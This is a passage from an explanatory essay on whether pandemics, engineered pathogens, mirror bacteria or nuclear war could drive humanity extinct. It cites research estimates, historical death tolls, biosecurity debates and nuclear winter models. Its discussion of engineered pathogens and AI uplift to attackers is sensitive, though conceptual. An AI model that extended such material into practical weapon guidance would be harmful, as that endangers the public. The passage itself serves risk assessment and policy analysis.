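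McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, describe three ways in which a species can lose this protection:

- **Reservoir hosts.** Another species, or another life stage of the same species, carries the infection without much harm. It keeps producing new infections however rare the vulnerable host becomes.
- **Transmission that does not fall with density.** Animals that seek each other out to mate go on doing so when there are few of them, and a biting insect can carry an infection between hosts that live far apart.
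- **Small numbers.** A population that the disease has cut to a few dozen can die out through a bad winter or a run of male births, even if the infection has gone.

De Castro and Bolker found that field studies most often cite reservoirs and a small population before the outbreak.

A short calculation shows why the way transmission responds to density is so important. Let $S$ be the number of healthy hosts and $I$ the number of infected ones, and suppose that every infected host dies, at a rate $\gamma$. If each infected host makes infectious contacts at a constant rate $\beta$ with whichever hosts are still alive, then

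$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{I}{S} = \beta - \gamma$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$ is above 1. The ratio of infected to healthy hosts then keeps growing until no host remains, and there is no threshold at which the infection stops. This result assumes that the disease kills every host it infects. If some hosts recover and become immune, they take up a growing share of the contacts, and at least they survive, so the species does too.

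The Tasmanian devil, a marsupial carnivore, suffers from a contagious cancer spread by biting, mostly around mating. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* warns that such a disease might have no threshold density, meaning no population density below which it dies out, so it could in principle drive its only host to extinction. But it also reports no known case in which a pathogen confined to one species had done so. The devils have declined sharply, but McCallum and colleagues point to rapid evolution in genes related to resistance.

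### Christmas Island's rats and the chytrid fungus

A survey by Katherine Smith and others, cited by McCallum and colleagues, linked infectious disease to only 31 of 833 known plant and animal extinctions since 1500, or 3.7%. The true share is probably higher, because parasites leave few traces once their hosts are gone, and biologists have often had no way to look for them. Most extinctions also have several causes, so disease may not have been the only cause of even these 31.

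The best-documented case of a mammal extinction linked to disease comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, where nobody lived until the late nineteenth century. The island had two native rat species when a ship accidentally brought black rats in 1899. Within five years the native rats were in steep decline. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013) report in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* that observers saw the normally nocturnal native rats wandering in daylight, apparently ill. By 1908 both species seemed to be extinct.

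In *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008) looked for the cause of the extinctions by testing museum specimens for a trypanosome, a single-celled parasite common in black rats. According to MacPhee and Greenwood, who took part in the work, the team found its DNA in black rats and in one of the native species, the Christmas Island rat. McCallum and colleagues add that it was absent from native rats collected before the black rats arrived. Every surviving specimen of the other native species, the bulldog rat, dates from before 1899, so its infection is only an inference. Because the Christmas Island rat is extinct, nobody can test whether the parasite would kill it. Still, the case fits the theory well, because the island was small, the native rats had no previous exposure, and the black rats could carry the infection and stay healthy.

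The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which causes a fatal skin disease in frogs and other amphibians, shows that disease can also wipe out species on continents. It came from the Korean peninsula, and the trade in amphibians spread it around the world during the past century. McCallum and colleagues blame it for more than 70 extinctions and about 500 endangered species, more than any other pathogen has caused among vertebrates. MacPhee and Greenwood are more cautious about how many amphibian species disease has wiped out, because many of them have also suffered from habitat loss or pollution.

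The fungus can spread without contact between frogs. Its infectious stage swims through water, tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts, and species that tolerate infection keep it circulating in the pond. A frog can therefore catch it even when almost no others of its species live nearby. Some affected species have nevertheless begun to recover.

### Which of these conditions humans meet

The most common condition for extinction by disease is a small population, and there are 8.2 billion humans. MacPhee and Greenwood think a single outbreak could wipe out a species only under the most extreme conditions. They think it much likelier that repeated outbreaks would reduce a species to between 50 and 500 individuals, after which it could die out by chance. For humans to go extinct this way, those survivors would have to be the only people left anywhere. An epidemic that reduced one valley to 50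 people would still leave people in the next valley, and people could move between the two.

Animal reservoirs are a more serious concern. Many human infections come from animals, and rats and mice have followed people to most of the places where they live. If such an animal carried a deadly disease without suffering from it, communities that had escaped the first wave could catch it later, even if they had closed their borders to travellers. But the animal would have to carry the infection to every inhabited region, including polar settlements and remote atolls. Unlike frogs, the people there could trap or poison the animal, or move away. According to *Extinction of the human species*, any extinction would also require people to fail to learn about the threat and respond to it.

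Human contacts do not fall in proportion to population either. People live in households, care for their sick and gather where there is food, so survivors in a nearly empty country might still meet often. *Integrating social behaviour, demography and disease dynamics in network models* describes the same problem in social animals, which can keep meeting as often while their numbers fall. But frequent contact within small groups also limits the spread, because the disease may kill one household or village quickly and cannot reach the next unless somebody travels there while infectious.

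The way a disease kills may limit its spread too. Suppose infected people recover at a rate $\gamma$ and die at a rate $\mu$, and can infect others until one or the other happens. Then

$$\text{lethality} = \frac{\mu}{\gamma+\mu}, \qquad \text{infectious period} = \frac{1}{\gamma+\mu}$$

If the recovery rate stays the same, raising lethality from 50% to 99% makes the infectious period 50 times shorter, which leaves less time to infect others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) therefore suggest in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* that evolution could work against maximally lethal natural pathogens. This trade-off between lethality and spread is only a tendency, because some infections spread long before they make anyone seriously ill.

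Genetic resistance also makes it harder for a disease to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie list it among the reasons a sceptic might doubt that disease could cause human extinction. If one person in a thousand had an unusual gene that let them survive an infection, 8.2 million people would live even if everyone caught it.

### What past pandemics did

The 1918 influenza spread to virtually every human community, with exceptions such as quarantined islands, and killed more than 50 million people, according to Millett and Snyder-Beattie. That was about 3% of the people then alive, although estimates range from 1% to 5%. The great majority of people it infected recovered. The plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed a larger share of the world's population, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie put at over 10%, or 25 million people, but it did not spread to the Americas or Australia.

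The worst losses followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Indigenous Americans had no immunity to several diseases that Europeans brought, and often faced more than one at once. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the population of the continents fell by around 90% over the following century, though war, enslavement and hunger added to the deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give losses of 86% for the Massachusett, 95% for the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% for the Western Abenaki, all peoples of north-eastern America.

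These figures show that disease can destroy most of a society, but the Western Abenaki still exist. If the whole world suffered the same proportional loss from a pandemic, 164 million people would survive, far more than any estimate of the minimum viable population.

No known disease combines the reach of the 1918 influenza with near-total lethality. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that some untreated infections kill almost every patient, and others infect more than 95% of a population. They worry that biotechnology might combine such properties, which they think natural evolution is unlikely to do.

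### What a long record of survival implies

Humanity's age provides a way to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including diseases nobody has identified. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume a constant annual extinction rate $\mu$. The probability of surviving for $t$ years is then

$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

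If $\mu$, the yearly rate of extinction from natural causes, were high, humanity would be very unlikely to have survived this long. The probability of surviving $t$ years falls to one in ten when $\mu = \ln(10)/t$, which can serve as an upper limit on the rate. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 per year. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, which gives 1 in 870,000. For near certainty, the threshold can be one in a million instead of one in ten, which raises the limit based on 200,000 years of survival to about 1 in 14,000 per year.

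The 1 in 870,000 figure is therefore an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. It is also the most optimistic of the three limits, because it requires treating two million years of different human species as a single record. Several of those species died out, though the genus survived.

This method may underestimate the risk of extinction, because any species that studies its own past will find that it has survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort the result. They modelled the time a species needs before it can study fossils, and found that if this ability arises by chance at a constant rate, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, however low that rate is. This is because, under a high extinction rate, the few species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early, and would look back on a short history. The method is unreliable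 if developing science always takes a long and nearly fixed time. The researchers consider this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

Seth Baum, who co-wrote the studies of refuges, objects that the Stone Age record is weak evidence about modern society. A disease that killed every member of an isolated band 50,000 years ago might have left no trace for archaeologists, but today an airline passenger could spread it worldwide. People now have more contact with animals that carry new infections, both in the wild and on factory farms. A pandemic could also keep so many people from work that food deliveries stopped, which would have mattered little to hunter-gatherers. Baum also describes a double catastrophe in which a pandemic interrupts a programme that cools the planet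 with particles in the upper atmosphere, and temperatures then rise abruptly.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could turn a local danger into a global one. But they calculate that a natural disease would have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year only if modern conditions had multiplied the old risk by at least 14, using their most cautious limit on that risk, or 870, using their most optimistic one.

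Baum's argument about vanished bands is a good reason not to apply the limit directly to pandemics, because travel now spreads disease far more widely. That does not mean extinction has become likely. Travel does not make an infection more lethal, and the modern world also has medicine, disease surveillance and a vastly larger population. Most of Baum's other examples concern the collapse of civilisation, which he thinks deserves as much attention as extinction. A breakdown in food supply would end the species only if it also killed the world's subsistence farmers.

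### Extrapolating from past death tolls

Vasco Grilo's *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* reaches a less reassuring result. He estimated the share of humanity that epidemics killed each year from 1500 to 2023, and fitted a power law to the worst years, as Hanson had done for wars. He then extended the curve to 100% of humanity to estimate the annual probability that a pandemic kills everyone. This estimate depends heavily on which years he includes.

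| Smallest annual death toll included | Implied annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.202% of humanity | 1 in 4,900 |
| 1.31% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 7.30% (the six worst years) | 1 in 1 million |
| 7.39% (the three worst years) | 1 in 93,000 |
| 10.1% (the two worst years) | $1.5 \times 10^{-34}$ |

Grilo thinks the most extreme years should count most in predicting extinction, but two data points are too few to support the last figure. He concluded that past death tolls alone cannot rule out a pandemic that causes extinction. In his similar studies of wars and terrorist attacks, by contrast, he had found astronomically low probabilities of extinction.

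The data behind the highest figures are weak. All six of the worst years fall between 1519 and 1548, and most of their deaths were in the Americas. As one reader objected, those epidemics happened because people met diseases that had long circulated in a larger, separate population. No such population exists today. Grilo also assumed that records from this period miss most deaths. His correction, borrowed from his work on wars, multiplies the recorded toll for 1520 by about 16.

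Another reader analysed the same dataset and found that a power law with a cut-off, which gives the largest pandemics much lower probabilities, appeared to fit well. Averages over short periods have a similar weakness, because a single event can dominate them. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises a widely cited estimate of annual pandemic deaths since 1918, in which the 1918 influenza raises the average almost tenfold.

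The power law also doesn't account for how an infection spreads. As deaths rose from 10% of humanity towards 100%, the disease would run short of susceptible people, the survivors would change their behaviour, and only the most isolated or resistant people would remain. These are reasons to expect Hanson's soft cutoff, which a plain power law leaves out.

The higher estimates also conflict with how long humanity has survived. At an annual risk of 1 in 4,900, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about one in a billion billion. The risk could be that high today only if nearly all of it were new. Grilo does not believe the 1 in 4,900 figure either. He told a reader that he would guess the annual probability of extinction from a natural pandemic at less than 1 in 10 billion.

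## Engineered pathogens and mirror bacteria

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and it has never favoured one for killing every host. A person designing a pathogen could have a different aim, so humanity's long record of surviving natural disease is weak evidence about engineered ones. The argument that an engineered pathogen could cause extinction has five premises:

1. Biological design can escape the limits that evolution sets on natural disease.
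2. Somebody will be able to make an extinction-level pathogen, and will release it deliberately or by accident.
3. Detection, protective measures and medicine will fail to stop it.
4. It will reach isolated and sheltered groups.
5. The remaining survivors will be too few, or too badly placed, to recover.

Most of the published debate is about how such pathogens could be designed, why anyone would release them, and how to defend against them. But even if every defence failed in the world's cities, humanity would survive as long as some isolated groups escaped infection and could rebuild.

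A critical review of *The Precipice* put numbers on a similar chain. The reviewer gave a 1% chance that a pathogen able to cause extinction is biologically possible at all. If it is, he gave a 10% chance that making it becomes feasible within a century, 20% that somebody produces and delivers it, 10% that public health measures fail and 10% that medicine fails. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the overall probability is their product:

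$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is 1 in 500,000 over a century. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, though it covers every kind of existential catastrophe. If each of the reviewer's five steps had an even chance of happening, the combined probability would be 1 in 32, close to Ord's figure. Two people's estimates can therefore differ by a factor of more than 10,000 just because one thinks each step is unlikely and the other gives each an even chance.

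### What design could change

The reviewer based his 1% figure partly on the fact that the deadliest infection known to pass readily between living people kills about 90% of those who catch it. If 90% of people worldwide died, 820 million would survive. He also argued that changing one property of a pathogen tends to change others. When researchers altered a virus to pass between animals more easily, it spread less efficiently than an established pandemic strain, and none of the animals that caught it from other animals died during the experiment.

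A reader with a background in biosecurity replied that evolution has never selected for a disease that kills everyone, so the absence of one in nature is little evidence that it is physically impossible. The reader accepted that such pathogens would be very hard to find, and reported that most people willing to give an opinion thought it would currently be extremely hard to cause extinction directly with a pandemic.

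This reply is a good reason to raise the 1%, but not to change the other figures. If the chance that such a pathogen is possible were 50%, the reviewer's combined estimate would be 1 in 10,000. Designing a pathogen also wouldn't remove the genetic differences between people, and nobody could know in advance that it would kill people of every age and ancestry.

This premise is difficult to debate in public because biosecurity researchers often withhold details that could help an attacker. The precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the strongest arguments for high estimates, and sceptics complain that nobody will tell them exactly what the threat is.

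### Who could make one, and who would

Biological weapons have so far killed few people compared with other weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of use or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000. In one wartime campaign, recorded attacks caused an average of 330 casualties, and one of them led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one killed anyone.

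Very few groups have wanted to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out lethal chemical attacks in the 1990s, sought biological weapons to cause extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. A state might want a weapon that threatened everyone in order to deter an invasion. Thorstad replies that states already have nuclear weapons for this purpose. The reviewer of *The Precipice* adds that a state could hardly prove it had such a pathogen without revealing enough for others to prepare against it. These are good reasons for a state not to build one, but several states spent heavily on indiscriminate biological weapons in the twentieth century, when the same objections applied.

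An accident requires no motive, and *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that a disastrous accident is more likely than a mass attack, though a deliberate release would probably do more harm. Accidents could therefore more plausibly cause a global catastrophe than extinction, unless a laboratory was already working on something that could kill nearly everyone.

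Thorstad mainly objects that Ord lists familiar facts, such as laboratory leaks and past weapons programmes, without showing how they lead to a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe. He quotes a specialist who concluded that the Soviet programme, after twenty years, had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of even one battle. He also cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect any bioterrorist attack to be crude and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest.

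Steven Byrnes objected, in a reply to Thorstad, that Ord's estimate runs to 2100. Biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is today, and nobody can have direct evidence about it yet. Other readers challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts reject high estimates, because he had cited only two papers and a panel of four. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the specialists' median probability that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100 rose from 0.7% to 1%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.1% to 0.01%. But about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, so they may not represent their fields.

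Byrnes is right that past failures do not limit what future technology could do. But this justifies wide uncertainty rather than any particular high estimate, and defences will also improve by 2085.

### AI as a tool in human hands

AI matters here mainly because it might let more people do what only specialists can do now. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Kevin Esvelt forecast that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a new pandemic single-handedly. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, who told her that biological weapons are difficult to make. She concluded that near-term AI may change this less than many people fear.

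*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no immediate risk from the models of its time, which are now well out of date. The best experimental evidence since then comes from a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. On the main measure, four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial therefore found no benefit from AI, but it was too small to rule out a modest one.

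The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps experts. A model can save a competent team months of work even if it can't turn a novice into a competent biologist. Nor did the trial test newer models, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, but it concerns the people most likely to attempt something beyond known diseases.

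Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence, because no attack on that scale has happened. If AI does make such attacks easier, that strengthens the premise that somebody could make a dangerous pathogen. It gives much less support to the premises about isolated groups and recovery, because technical advice to an attacker does not get an infection onto an island with closed borders.

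### Three rough models of the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons and research in three ways, all of which they describe as initial guesses.

In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, forty times the figure for a natural pandemic. Nobody had tested whether the participants were good at forecasting, and the results were not adjusted for who chose to answer.

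Millett and Snyder-Beattie's next model uses a risk assessment of research on potential pandemic pathogens. In that assessment, the annual chance that an accident in an American laboratory would start a global pandemic was estimated at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

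The remaining model extends a power law, as Hanson did for wars. For biological and chemical terrorism, they used an exponent of 0.5, which makes very large attacks far more likely than Hanson's 1.4 for terrorism in general. The share of attacks that kill more than five billion people is then

$$(5 \times 10^9)^{-0.5} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5}$$

They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a death toll would lead to extinction. For war, they used Hanson's exponent of 0.41 and assumed one new war every two years and a 10% chance that biological weapons caused the deaths.

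| Method | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Conference survey, spread evenly over the years to 2100 | about 1 in 4,600 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.3 million |
| Terrorism, by power law | 1 in 710,000 |
| Biological warfare, by power law | 1 in 2 million |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 10,000. None of the models includes how a pandemic would kill the last survivors. Five billion deaths today would leave 3.2 billion people alive, and Rodriguez's analysis suggests that extinction becomes likely only when fewer than about 80,000 remain. A 10% chance of extinction after five billion deaths therefore looks much too high.

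The laboratory and power-law models rely on past data, so they leave out the technological progress that causes most of the concern. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also argue that uncertainty about a very low estimate should usually raise it. Suppose an annual risk estimate of one in a million has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 1,000. The overall annual risk is then about 1 in 90,000, roughly eleven times the original estimate. The reasoning is valid, but the answer depends almost entirely on the 1% and the 1 in 1,000, which need evidence. Thorstad finds little credible support for the models, and points out that many of their results are still orders of magnitude below leading effective altruists' estimates.

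### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outbreak could defeat present defences. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a very contagious and visibly deadly disease kills or frightens so many essential workers that supplies of food, water and power fail and law enforcement breaks down. Fear alone could be enough, since workers might stay at home even while cases were falling. In a "stealth" pandemic, an infection spreads through most of humanity with few symptoms and causes severe harm only years later.

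They think either is more likely to come from a weapons programme or a deliberate release than from nature, and they put the annual probability of a natural wildfire pandemic between negligible and 0.1%. They expect that losing the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser would by itself cause three billion people to starve.

Gopal and colleagues write about the collapse of societies, and neither scenario leads directly to extinction. A wildfire pandemic would be obvious, so remote communities would have good reason to turn travellers away. Subsistence farmers also depend much less on the services that would fail.

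A stealth pandemic is more dangerous to islands because people can't quarantine against an infection they don't know about. Tristan da Cunha might admit infected visitors for years before anyone fell ill. Peoples who avoid outsiders altogether could still escape, and researchers would have some time to find a treatment before most of the infected became ill. In both scenarios, a carrier has to bring the infection into a community.

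### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria might not need a human carrier. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed DNA. Nobody has made one, though chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules.

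In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal *Science* that creating mirror bacteria could be extremely dangerous, and published a 300-page technical report. According to 80,000 Hours, the group included many of the people who had been working towards making the bacteria.

The danger is that immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria might not recognise mirror-image molecules. Immune systems detect many bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and these viruses rely on molecular shapes too. According to the University of Manchester's summary, the analysis concluded that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and possibly plants, and could escape the predators that normally control bacterial numbers. The *Technical report on mirror bacteria* warns of infections in an unprecedentedly wide range of multicellular organisms.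 One of the scientists compared living in a contaminated area to having a severe immune deficiency, because contact with dust or soil could be fatal.

If this is correct, mirror bacteria could undermine several kinds of protection at once. Closing a border doesn't stop an organism that spreads through soil, water or wild animals. A community that kept every person free of infection could still lose its crops and livestock. Mirror bacteria would therefore raise the chance of a shared disaster that kills every group. Adding islands or refuges would not reduce that chance unless some of them were protected in a different way.

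However, that chance could still be small. A mirror bacterium would have to find enough usable food, since many nutrients also come in only one of the two forms. It would have to grow fast enough inside the body to cause disease, establish itself in every inhabited climate, and kill nearly everyone exposed to it. The scientists who issued the warning describe the worst outcomes as speculative. They inferred the danger from chemistry, immunology and ecology, because the only direct test would be to create the organism. Their warning is more credible because they knew the field and had reasons to want the research to continue, but that does not show that all of these conditions would be met.

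Estimates of when mirror life could become possible also differ. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, written when the warning came out, described it as decades away unless AI or other technology sped up the research. 80,000 Hours thinks it might become possible in less than a decade.

### What scientists and governments have done since the warning

Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who co-wrote the technical report, told the American Association of Immunologists (2025) that an uncontrolled escape could be "devastating for the entire world" and that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester later that year. The news site ECOticias reports that participants broadly agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous, but that debate continues about earlier stages of research. It also reports that UNESCO's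 International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.

The hardest question is where research that could lead to mirror life should stop. Mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce are far less worrying than living mirror cells, but some of the research on them brings mirror life closer. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, as a red line. A ban on making one would stop work well short of a living organism, but would also rule out some research that might be harmless and useful.

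Funders have acted sooner than legislators. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, or have told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The British research funder UKRI added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, followed by discussion of regulating the key technologies. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, suggests in *Risky Business* that suppliers of critical tools and materials screen their customers.

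The National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop on the subject as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which promotes discussion of the risks, supported meetings of immunologists and national ethics councils. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* lists further plans with Africa's science academies and the National University of Singapore. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes mirror life as hypothetical. A panel covered by GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) discussed "adaptive governance", meaning oversight that can keep pace with the technology, and asked who was funding the warnings.

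Most of these measures are voluntary. They could work well while only a few specialised laboratories can make progress, because those laboratories need grants and unusual materials. The measures would offer less protection if the work became cheap or if a government pursued it in secret.

### Defences, and who could use them

A defence that keeps a large country running, such as a vaccine, may be of little use to a few thousand isolated people. Gopal and colleagues note that it took 586 days to develop COVID-19 vaccines and deliver them to a billion people, whereas the Omicron variant infected about half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery. The American government aims to make vaccines widely available within 130 days of identifying a new threat. A small community that had kept the disease out could wait longer than that, but it couldn't make its own vaccine if the factories elsewhere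 had closed.

Early detection would help almost everyone. Gopal and colleagues propose sequencing the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft and major travel hubs, and looking for any sequence whose quantity grows exponentially. This could reveal a stealth pandemic before patients fall ill. *The four pillars*, a proposal for defences against unknown biological threats, sets the goal of recognising any new pathogen at least a month before most people catch it. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month and grow about 1,000-fold, so the pathogen would have to be recognised by the time about 0.1% of people had been infected. A month's warning is enough time for an island to close its border.

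Respirators are cheap and don't depend on vaccine production. *The four pillars* recommends reusable rubber masks that cost less than $50, last more than ten years in storage and filter out 99% of particles. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one that also filters exhaled air, the dose the healthy person inhales falls by a factor of $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$. But Gopal and colleagues say that most users would not get even a tenfold reduction from such masks, because each one has to fit the wearer's face and fitting millions of people is impractical. They prefer devices that blow clean air around the face, at a target price of about $200. Poor fit is a smaller problem for a small community, which could test the fit of every mask, than for a country trying to equip tens of millions of workers.

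*The four pillars* also proposes making ordinary buildings safer with filters, ultraviolet light or disinfecting vapours. It suggests households might improvise filters from insulation and use furnace fans to keep contaminated air out. This is speculative, and its supporters say they need to test it.

The table compares how much each defence would help a small community.

| Defence | Infection passed between people | Mirror bacteria in the environment |
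|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Gives time to close the border | Gives time to prepare sealed buildings |
| Respirators | Protect those who must meet outsiders | Needed whenever anyone goes outside |
| Clean indoor air | Useful if an infected person arrives | Essential for eating and sleeping safely |
| Vaccines and drugs | Usually depend on factories elsewhere | Nobody has yet shown that any would work |
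| Stored food | Lets the community wait for the danger to pass | Buys time, but crops would also need protection |

Respirators might also be less effective against mirror bacteria, because people would be exposed through soil and dust rather than by another person who could wear a mask. *The four pillars* notes that Finland and Switzerland have shelters that could protect their populations against biological threats, but treats this as a small achievement because they cover only about 0.2% of humanity. That is still about 16 million people, thousands of times the tournament's extinction threshold. The shelters would prevent extinction only if the people inside could eventually grow food without becoming infected, since their reserves would run out long before contaminated soil was likely to become safe.

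David Vetter, an American boy born with a severe immune deficiency, lived for 12 years in sterile rooms and a plastic enclosure. His case shows that people can survive for years without a working immune system if nothing infectious reaches them. But he relied on people outside, who could move about freely, to supply his food, power and clean equipment. If mirror bacteria spread worldwide, a sheltered community would have to supply all of this itself.

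## Nuclear war and climate change

Nuclear war and climate change could affect everyone much more easily than a pandemic could, because distance and closed borders don't keep out cold or heat. Whether either could cause human extinction depends on how lethal the hunger, cold or heat would be in the least affected places.

A nuclear war would kill people near the explosions through blast and burns, and others downwind through radioactive fallout. If burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere, the loss of sunlight would also ruin harvests in countries that had not been bombed.

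### Warheads, blast and fallout

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were available for use, including 4,012 on missiles or with aircraft. The world total exceeded 70,000 in the 1980s and is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. New warheads may soon enter stockpiles faster than retired ones are dismantled. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

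These weapons could not kill everyone by blast alone. In a 2022 study of famine after nuclear war, Lili Xia and colleagues considered an attack in which 4,400 warheads, each about seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, explode over cities in seven countries. They estimated that it would immediately kill 360 million people, or about 4% of humanity. At the same average number of deaths per warhead, exploding all 12,187 warheads would kill about a billion people. That is probably too high, because attackers would run out of large cities to hit.

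Fallout reaches further than blast, but it weakens quickly. An explosion near the ground draws up debris that falls back as radioactive dust, much of it within a day. If $R_1$ is the radiation level one hour after the explosion, the level after $t$ hours is roughly

$$R(t) = R_1\,t^{-1.2}$$

Fallout radiation drops to about 1% of its original level after two days and about 0.1% after two weeks. People who can stay in a basement for those two weeks avoid most of the dose.

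Finer particles spread around the world, and the nuclear tests of the Cold War give some idea of their effect. According to the UN's scientific committee on radiation, tests in the atmosphere released 440 megatons, the same as the yield of Xia's 4,400 warheads. At its peak in 1963, the fallout added about 5% to the average person's natural radiation dose. The tests took place over 35 years and mostly in remote places, so a war would do far more damage around its targets. Strikes on nuclear power stations would also add longer-lived contamination. But fallout on this scale would be far too weak to kill the populations of distant countries.

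### From burning cities to famine

In 1983 a group that included the astrophysicist Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from a nuclear war between the superpowers could cause freezing temperatures in summer. Biologists wrote in a companion paper that they could not exclude human extinction. Later models predicted less extreme cold but kept the same basic sequence from war to smoke to cooling, and every step of it is uncertain.

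| Step | What has to happen | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Warheads explode over cities | How many a state would fire, and whether at cities or military sites |
| Fire | Small fires merge into a firestorm | How much fuel a modern city contains, and how collapsed buildings burn |
| Soot | Burning material gives off black carbon | How much of the fuel turns into soot |
| Rise | Hot air and then sunlight lift the soot above the weather | How much rain washes out on the way up |
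| Cooling | The soot blocks sunlight for years | The size and shape of the particles |
| Harvests | Crops fail in the cold and the dark | Whether farmers can switch crops or plant elsewhere |
| Famine | People run out of food | Trade, rationing and emergency foods |

Height is crucial because rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins at an altitude of roughly 10 to 15 kilometres, has almost no rain. Mills and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, calculated that soot there would decline with a time constant of 8.7 years, so the share left after $t$ years is

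$$e^{-t/8.7}$$

About 56% of the soot would remain after five years and 32% after ten. Earlier studies used time constants of 4 to 6.5 years, which would leave 8% to 21% after ten years. Mills and colleagues also found that the soot would heat the stratosphere and destroy 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas, letting through more ultraviolet light.

Xia and colleagues assumed that soot was already in the stratosphere and estimated its effects on crops and fisheries. They used population and food supply data from 2010, when the countries in the study had a total of 6.7 billion people.

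| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads and yield | Immediate deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
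| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| United States–Russia, with allies and China | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

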